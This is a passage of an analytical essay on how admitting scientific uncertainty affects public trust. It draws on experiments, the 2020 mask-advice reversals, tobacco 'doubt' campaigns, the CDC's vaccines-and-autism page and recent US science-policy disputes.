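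After the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the new research, both groups lost trust, but people who had heard the confident version lost more. The gap in trust was then 0.34 standard deviations. This is roughly twice the drop that van der Bles and colleagues found in people's trust in a number when it was given as a range. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further among people who had heard the confident version.

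The cautious version helped even though its range was also wrong, since 40% is below 50%. So part of the benefit may have come from the explanation of why the estimate was imprecise, or from the more modest promises about lifting restrictions. The experiment cannot separate their effects from that of the range.

Other studies mostly agree that admitting uncertainty helps protect trust. Gretton and Mastroianni report that Charlotte Dries and colleagues found some protection in a 2024 experiment on changing evidence about COVID-19 vaccines. Batteux and colleagues mention experiments with forecasts that had gone wrong. Investors trusted financial forecasters more if the forecasters had acknowledged uncertainty, and people who learned of a terrorist attack found forecasters more credible if they had done so. Acknowledging uncertainty made no difference for geological forecasts. In *Trust Development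 in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people who worked with an artificial agent lost less trust in it after it gave bad advice if it had stated its uncertainty.

With these results, the rule used for the flood barriers can roughly indicate when a caveat is worth including. In van der Bles's pooled results, giving a range lowered trust in the source by 0.03 standard deviations. In Batteux's experiment, a caveat prevented a loss of 0.34 when the conclusion later changed. If both figures apply, a range is worth including when the chance of a change is above 0.03/0.34, or about 9%. A vague caveat lowers trust by 0.21, which raises the threshold to about 62%. The figures come from different experiments, so they are only a guide, but they show why the form of the caveat matters.

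Many medical conclusions change more than 9% of the time. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 363 papers that retested established medical practices. Of these papers, 40% found the practice no better than what it had replaced. Researchers may well choose to retest practices they already doubt, so the rate for medicine as a whole is probably lower.

Kreps and Kriner also looked at forecasts that later changed, and found that playing down uncertainty can raise support for policies at first, but that reversals may shrink this gain or even lower trust in science. Overstating the evidence may therefore help an official who needs support for one week, but it probably won't help a health agency that needs people to listen for years.

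Brown and colleagues argue that doctors and scientists should be open about uncertainty regardless of its effect on trust, because patients need to know about it to make their own decisions. On this view, trust is misplaced if it depends on patients not knowing how weak the evidence is. That seems right, but it leaves open how to describe the uncertainty. A frightened patient may learn more from a numerical range than from a general warning that research is often wrong.

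### The advice on masks in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities reversed their advice on masks within weeks:

| Date in 2020 | Advice to the public |
|---|---|
| 29 February | The US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tells people to stop buying masks, which he says are "NOT effective" at protecting the general public |
| 8 March | Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, says on television that there is no reason to walk around with a mask |
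| 3 April | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends cloth face coverings where people cannot keep their distance |
| 6 April | The World Health Organization (WHO) says there is "currently no evidence" that masks protect healthy people in the wider community |
| 5 June | The WHO advises governments to encourage fabric masks where the virus is spreading widely and people cannot keep their distance |

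In February, nobody knew how well masks would work against the new virus if the general public wore them. Researchers had run randomised trials in households and student halls, but these mostly tested masks against flu. Many participants had not worn their masks consistently, and the results were inconclusive.

Some of the evidence then changed. Officials had mainly wanted people with symptoms to wear masks, which made sense if people without symptoms rarely spread the virus. In March, investigators tested the residents of a nursing home near Seattle and found 23 who were infected, 13 of whom had no symptoms at the time. If people could be infectious without knowing it, the case for everyone wearing a mask to protect others was stronger. The CDC gave this as its reason for changing its advice.

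The policy also depended on the supply of masks. Hospitals were short of medical masks, and Adams warned in the same message that shortages would put health workers at risk. In April the CDC recommended homemade cloth coverings and asked people to leave medical masks for hospitals. Suppose officials had thought all along that there was a 30% chance that masks on the public would slow the virus. That might be too low to justify taking masks from nurses, but it is easily high enough to justify asking people to tie a scarf over their faces, so the advice could have reversed without any change in the probability.

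Finally, some officials had overstated what they knew. Researchers had not clearly detected a benefit from masks in the trials, but that did not show that masks were ineffective. The WHO's "no evidence" was easier to defend, because the WHO had no direct trials of healthy people wearing masks against this virus, but many listeners must have taken it to mean that masks do not work. It was also hard to understand why masks would be useless to the public but vital to nurses. Nurses' training and close contact with patients might explain the difference, but a one-line warning had no room for that explanation.

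Adams could have said that nobody knew whether masks would protect the public, that hospitals urgently needed the supply, and that the advice might change. He would not have had to take back any of that in April.

Officials later exaggerated in the other direction too. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told senators that his mask was "more guaranteed to protect me" than a vaccine might be. Later trials were much less decisive. In a Danish trial of about 6,000 people, 1.8% of those advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a much larger trial in Bangladesh, researchers persuaded more villagers to wear masks and found about 9% fewer confirmed infections with symptoms. Both trials tested the effect of encouraging people to wear masks. If many people do not comply, that effect is smaller than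 the effect of wearing a mask all the time.

The reversal seems to have cost experts some credibility, although its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that happened in 2020. Big Think, an online magazine, cites Pew Research Center polls in which a growing share of Americans said that changing guidelines had left them confused and less confident in health officials' recommendations. Between 3 April and 5 June, the CDC and the WHO also gave the public different advice. If the red meat experiment is a guide, this disagreement may have done more damage than the change itself.

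### Telling people to expect changes

In a 2021 experiment, Jeremy Gretton and colleagues reminded people how COVID-19 guidance had changed, including advice on masks. The reminders could lower experts' credibility, but Gretton and Mastroianni report that the damage was smaller when people had first read that such changes are expected and a sign of scientific progress.

Researchers call this "normalising" uncertainty, and its timing may matter. In another experiment, people who first read about how science develops had more positive attitudes to science after seeing conflicting messages on topics such as alcohol and cancer screening. These results fit Rabinovich and Morton's finding that people who see science as a debate respond better to uncertain messages about climate change.

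Reassurance has worked less well when it came in the same message as the uncertainty. In a Spanish experiment about an imaginary flu outbreak, the health ministry lost trust by expressing uncertainty, even when it added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. In a study of changed advice on antibiotics, an explanation afterwards made no difference, but the change had not harmed the doctors' credibility.

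Surveys give some indirect support. *An anchor in troubled times* found that Germans who saw controversies among scientists as part of scientific progress were more likely to trust science in both April and November 2020. But this is a correlation, and people who already trust scientists may view their disagreements more favorably.

Some scientists tried the approach with the public. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* quotes an Irish Times article from May 2020 explaining that science "does not result in absolute certitude" and reports its findings "with error bars". Such articles could help readers accept a later correction, but they could also give officials an excuse for careless claims. "Science changes" fairly explains why the CDC took account of infected people without symptoms, but not why anybody said that masks were not effective when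 the trials had been inconclusive.

Nearly all of this research concerns a single message and at most one correction. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no study on what happens to trust when people repeatedly hear experts admit uncertainty, as they did throughout the pandemic. People might get used to it and expect revisions, or tire of it and stop listening.

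## How demands for proof are used against scientific conclusions

A scientist who admits uncertainty also gives an opponent something to quote. Companies and politicians who want to stop a regulation often argue like this:

- Scientists admit they are not certain that the product is harmful.
- So nobody has proved that it is harmful.
- So the government has no good reason to act.

The argument uses "proved" in two senses. If proof must exclude every possibility of error, the harm is unproved, but so is the circulation of blood, which surgeons rely on every day. A government may be right to wait for proof in the weaker sense, which only has to meet the standard that suits the decision, but scientists can meet that standard without being certain.

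The same reasoning counts against the opposite claim. Suppose the evidence gives a 90% chance that a weedkiller damages people's kidneys (the figure is invented). Its manufacturer says it should stay on sale because nobody has proved it harmful. But nobody has proved it safe either, and the chance that it is safe is only 10%. Someone who treats both claims as equally uncertain commits Yudkowsky's fallacy of gray. Leaving the weedkiller on sale is also a decision, and under the rule for the flood barriers, a much smaller chance of harm could justify a ban.

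A more reasonable opponent of regulation could say that the state should carry the burden of proof, because bans put people out of work. That is a value judgement, and a country could decide to require an 80% chance of harm before it bans anything. But it has to choose a threshold that evidence can reach, because a government that requires 100% will never ban anything.

In December 2004, two American agencies drew opposite conclusions from uncertainty on successive days because they made different assumptions about what they did not know. Freudenburg recounts in *SCAMming environmental policy* that a federal task force could not be sure that drugs imported from Canada would be safe, so it recommended keeping the imports illegal. The next day, the Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, so it dropped its requirement for environmental impact statements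 in forest plans.

Freudenburg and colleagues (2008) argue in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* that calls for certainty are often a deliberate tactic. If an industry can persuade an agency not to regulate until the evidence is unambiguous, it can keep selling a risky product for decades. They call their study exploratory and used controversies that others had already documented, so it cannot show how often companies use the tactic or how often it works. Freudenburg also sorts scientific answers into yes, no and maybe, and says most are maybe. That category includes both a 5% and a 95% chance of harm, which a regulator needs to tell apart.

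### What the tobacco companies did

The best evidence that demands for proof can be a deliberate tactic comes from the tobacco industry, because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal documents. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway used these documents in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), as did the epidemiologist David Michaels in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008).

In December 1953, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss research linking smoking to lung cancer. The next month they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was "no proof" that cigarettes were one of the causes of lung cancer, and it promised to pay for more research. The companies did fund real science, much of it on other possible causes of disease. A tobacco executive later wrote "Doubt is our product," which Project Syndicate calls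 the perfect slogan for the campaign.

Some of the doubts were reasonable. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, a leading statistician and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that some gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a gene that caused the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of any such gene. This did not rule out Fisher's explanation, but it showed how strongly the gene would have to be linked to smoking.

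The philosopher David Harker calls this kind of dispute a created controversy, in which experts broadly agree but the public thinks they are deeply divided. Michaels describes similar campaigns over lead, asbestos and beryllium, a metal whose dust scars the lungs. Oreskes and Conway describe one over acid rain. According to LitCharts, a study guide to their book, two physicists helped write a 1984 government report that called the evidence too weak to justify action. Congress passed a law against acid rain in 1990, but a think tank that one of them had helped found was still saying in 2007 that nobody had studied the problem enough.

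Public health teachers often answer such demands with the story of John Snow, which Nieman Reports retells. In 1854 Snow traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump and persuaded officials to remove its handle, decades before most doctors accepted that a bacterium causes cholera. New cases were already falling when the handle was removed, so removing it may not have saved many people. It was still the right decision, because it cost almost nothing and Snow had good evidence that the water was dangerous.

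### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the demand for proof against its own advice. Its website had said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. Under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, the agency replaced that text. The new text, *Autism and Vaccines*, said the claim that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

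No study can rule out an effect too small for it to detect. In the Danish study that The Atlanta Voice describes, Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom received an autism diagnosis. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were diagnosed 0.93 times as often as the others, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The interval includes 1, the value for no effect, but also a 2% increase in risk, so in the CDC's sense the study has not ruled out harm.

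But it also includes a 15% reduction. By the same standard, the CDC could have written that studies have not ruled out the possibility that the MMR vaccine prevents autism.

A bigger study would narrow the interval but not reduce its width to zero. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of children, so researchers would need roughly 8,300 times as many, or about 5.5 billion, to exclude an increase as small as 0.1%. That is far more children than are alive. Even then, a small systematic error, such as parents of vaccinated children seeing doctors more often, could produce a difference of that size.

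The upper end of the interval, a 2% increase, tells a parent much more than the fact that the interval includes some harm. About 1% of the Danish children had a diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean 2 extra cases among 10,000 vaccinated children, and the best estimate is that there are none. An effect that small could not explain the rise in American diagnoses from 1 in 150 eight-year-olds in 2000 to 1 in 31 in 2022. Even if no child had received the MMR vaccine in 2000 and every child had by 2022, a 2% increase would have changed 1 in 150 to only 1 in 147. About one in five unvaccinated Americans who catch measles are hospitalized.

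The Danish interval accounts only for chance, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher than 2%. However, the finding does not depend on the Danish data alone. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* counts 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism in seven countries, with 5.6 million people in total.

The CDC page's argument is stronger for the other infant vaccines. Official reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. The old page made the same claim about all vaccines, although researchers had studied MMR far more thoroughly than the rest. A better revision would have explained this difference in evidence and given an upper limit on any possible effect wherever one existed.

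The CDC page applies different standards to different results. It dismisses the MMR studies partly because observational research cannot prove causation, then cites observational research that suggests harm. One example is a Danish study of aluminium, an ingredient in some infant vaccines. Niklas Andersson and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1.2 million children and found no increase in autism or other developmental disorders among those who received more aluminium from vaccines. The page highlights a 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years. But the study covered 50 conditions. Even if aluminium affected none of them, one or two would probably show a statistically significant increase by chance, and dividing the children by year of birth adds many more comparisons in which that could happen.

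The page also relies on a 2010 study that found more autism among boys who had received the hepatitis B vaccine. The publisher retracted the study in May 2026, after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the agency kept the reference when it edited the page that July.

That edit replaced a footnote to the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism". The old footnote explained that the CDC had kept the heading only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate's health committee. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026), the new footnote says that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism", and the rest of the page is unchanged. Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith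 and agreed to support the nominee for CDC director, but still said the page was wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of autism researchers, objected that scientists know a great deal about the causes, which are mainly genetic.

On 10 August President Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer vaccines for children and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research programme had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link. The claim that a link was "not ruled out" had been a reason for more research, and within nine months it was part of the background to a change in policy.

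### An executive order about uncertainty

In May 2025, six months before the CDC changed its page, Trump signed an executive order on how federal agencies should use science. The order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires staff to document uncertainties, including how they carry through a model, and to tell the public how large they are. Agencies must release the data and models behind influential findings. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent.

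Much of this could have come from Manski or from the IPCC's guidance, and some of the order's complaints are fair. One is that researchers often presented RCP 8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as the world's likely future. Many climate scientists now agree that it was never likely. Another is that the federal fisheries service restricted lobster fishing to protect right whales, based on a worst-case projection that it thought was very likely wrong. An appeals court rejected the service's approach.

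The rule on unlikely scenarios could also do damage if agencies apply it too strictly. A flood with a 5% chance of happening is unlikely, but a town may need that figure to decide whether to put up barriers. The exception for pertinent scenarios would allow an agency to consider that figure, so the rule's effect depends on who decides what is pertinent.

Supporters see the order as overdue. Marlo Lewis, a fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, calls the order "a sea-change in national policy" in the institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. The institute also points to the order's protection for dissenting scientific opinions. Critics dispute the order's opening claim that confidence in scientists has fallen significantly over five years. *Executive Order ‘Restoring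 Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, responds that confidence is lower than before the pandemic but had begun to rise again.

The more serious objection is to how agencies enforce the order. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee, usually a political one, to run the process for judging whether employees have broken the rules. The appointee may refer cases for discipline, and may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to. The order generally permits no other process. Every scientific statement leaves out some uncertainty, so an appointee who dislikes a finding can almost always fault how scientists expressed it.

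Agencies have so far adopted the order's language more visibly than its standards. The Treasury Department's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* and the Commerce Department's page on the order both list its nine principles. On its page, the CDC promises to add "gold-standard science", and the August 2026 vaccine order has "gold standard" in its title. But the White House and Kennedy's autism project both fall short of the order's rules on transparency. The White House did not answer when Seitz and Armour asked what research had informed the president's views, and Tager-Flusberg told them the autism project was the most closed she had ever heard of.

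The order and the CDC page also rely on the same older law, known as the Data Quality Act or the Information Quality Act, which lets outsiders ask agencies to correct what they publish. Jim Tozzi, a lobbyist whose clients had included the tobacco company Philip Morris, helped write it in 2000. Agencies should correct their mistakes, but if a conclusion has to be certain to count as correct, anyone can use the law to challenge any conclusion.

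### The Energy Department's climate report

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report by five researchers whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen for their doubts about mainstream climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the warming would do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited a draft of their report in a proposal to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The EPA's limits on emissions from cars depended on that finding.

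The report stresses that climate models give a sensitivity from 1.8 to 5.7 °C. That is true of the models, but it understates what climate scientists know, because the IPCC did not base its narrower range on the models' spread. The report then prefers lower estimates based on observations, taking one side of the dispute over the pattern effect and giving the other little weight.

It also says that American records show no long-term increase in hurricanes, tornadoes, floods or droughts. The IPCC was also cautious about hurricanes. But when events are rare, failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. About 17 hurricanes hit the United States in a typical decade. If warming made them 10% more frequent from one 50-year period to the next, the expected count would rise from about 85 to 93 or 94, but chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two counts by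 about 13. Comparing the two periods would detect the increase only about one time in ten.

Within four months, one department was reassured about hurricanes because nobody had detected an effect, and another was worried about the MMR vaccine because nobody had ruled one out. Both should have based their judgment on how large an effect the evidence allows. The hurricane records allow a fairly large increase, whereas the MMR studies allow only a tiny one.

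More than 85 climate scientists responded to the Energy Department's report with a review of over 400 pages, in which they accused the department of misrepresenting research and picking favourable data. In September, the National Academies published their own assessment, which concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate, that researchers had since resolved much of what was uncertain then, and that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute". They also reported clear increases in extreme heat and very heavy one-day rainfall, neither of which is on the Energy Department's list of extremes that lack a trend. Scientists still dispute how much harm greenhouse gases do, so "beyond scientific dispute" fits only the claim that they do harm.

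The Clean Air Act sets a low standard of proof and has never required certainty. Under it, the EPA must regulate vehicle pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding and the vehicle limits the next month, but it no longer relied on the group's report. It argued mainly that the Act does not give it the power to regulate vehicles to address climate change, so the scientists' much stronger case on the evidence did not decide the outcome. Opponents challenged the repeal in court.

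### When dissent is right and when it does harm

Dissenters are sometimes right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, but two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, blamed a bacterium. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. Within about a decade, doctors were routinely treating ulcers with antibiotics.

Scientists and officials also sometimes claim more than they know, as the US Surgeon General did about masks. In February 2020, 27 scientists wrote in *The Lancet* to condemn "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Nobody had enough evidence at the time to rule out a laboratory accident, and the question is still open. People who remember such statements have some reason to doubt later ones.

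The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried in 2015 to say when dissent harms science itself. They had climate science in mind, where researchers spend time answering baseless objections and may avoid a subject, or soften their conclusions, for fear of attack. In their account, dissent is harmful if it meets four conditions together. Two of these concern "producer risk", the harm to a company if people wrongly judge its product dangerous, and "public risk", the harm to everyone else if people wrongly judge it safe. Here is how three of the cases above seem to fare:

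| Condition | Tobacco companies | CDC vaccine page | Energy Department report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the accepted conclusion would do severe harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dissenting research breaks established standards | Often | Yes | Critics say so, its authors disagree |
| Dissenters avoid producer risk at the public's expense | Yes | No | Largely |
| The two risks fall mostly on different people | Yes | Yes | Partly, since drivers also pay for regulation |

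The conditions fit tobacco, the kind of case they seem designed for, and exclude Marshall, who was not protecting any producer. But they also exclude the CDC page, which was hardly meant to protect vaccine manufacturers, and Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who questioned whether HIV causes AIDS while his government delayed treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010) quotes a description of "manufactured controversy" over the cause of a disease as arguments that "exploit inherent uncertainty and urge delay", which can happen with no industry involved.

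Biddle and Leuschner say only that dissent meeting all four conditions is harmful, so dissent that fails one may still be harmful. Widening their account to cover any dissenter who plays down risks to other people would include the CDC page, since babies too young for the MMR vaccine depend on others being vaccinated. It would also make somebody like Marshall easier to condemn, because his critics could have said he was risking patients' health.

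The verdict on the Energy Department's report depends mostly on whether it broke established standards, which the two sides were already arguing about. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, two other philosophers, doubt that anyone can find criteria that reliably identify harmful dissent. They worry that scientists would use such criteria to dismiss good objections along with bad ones. They are probably right that a general test would not settle an ongoing dispute, but people can still identify bad arguments one at a time, as Cornfield did.

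A more practical test is to ask dissenters for an estimate, a range, and some idea of what evidence would change their minds, as the public can reasonably ask of any scientist. The Energy Department's report partly passes because it favoured low values for climate sensitivity, which can be tested. Satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance already count somewhat against those values. The tobacco companies never said how much evidence would be enough. The CDC page does not state how large an effect vaccines might have, or how small the upper limit would have to be before the agency restored the old wording.
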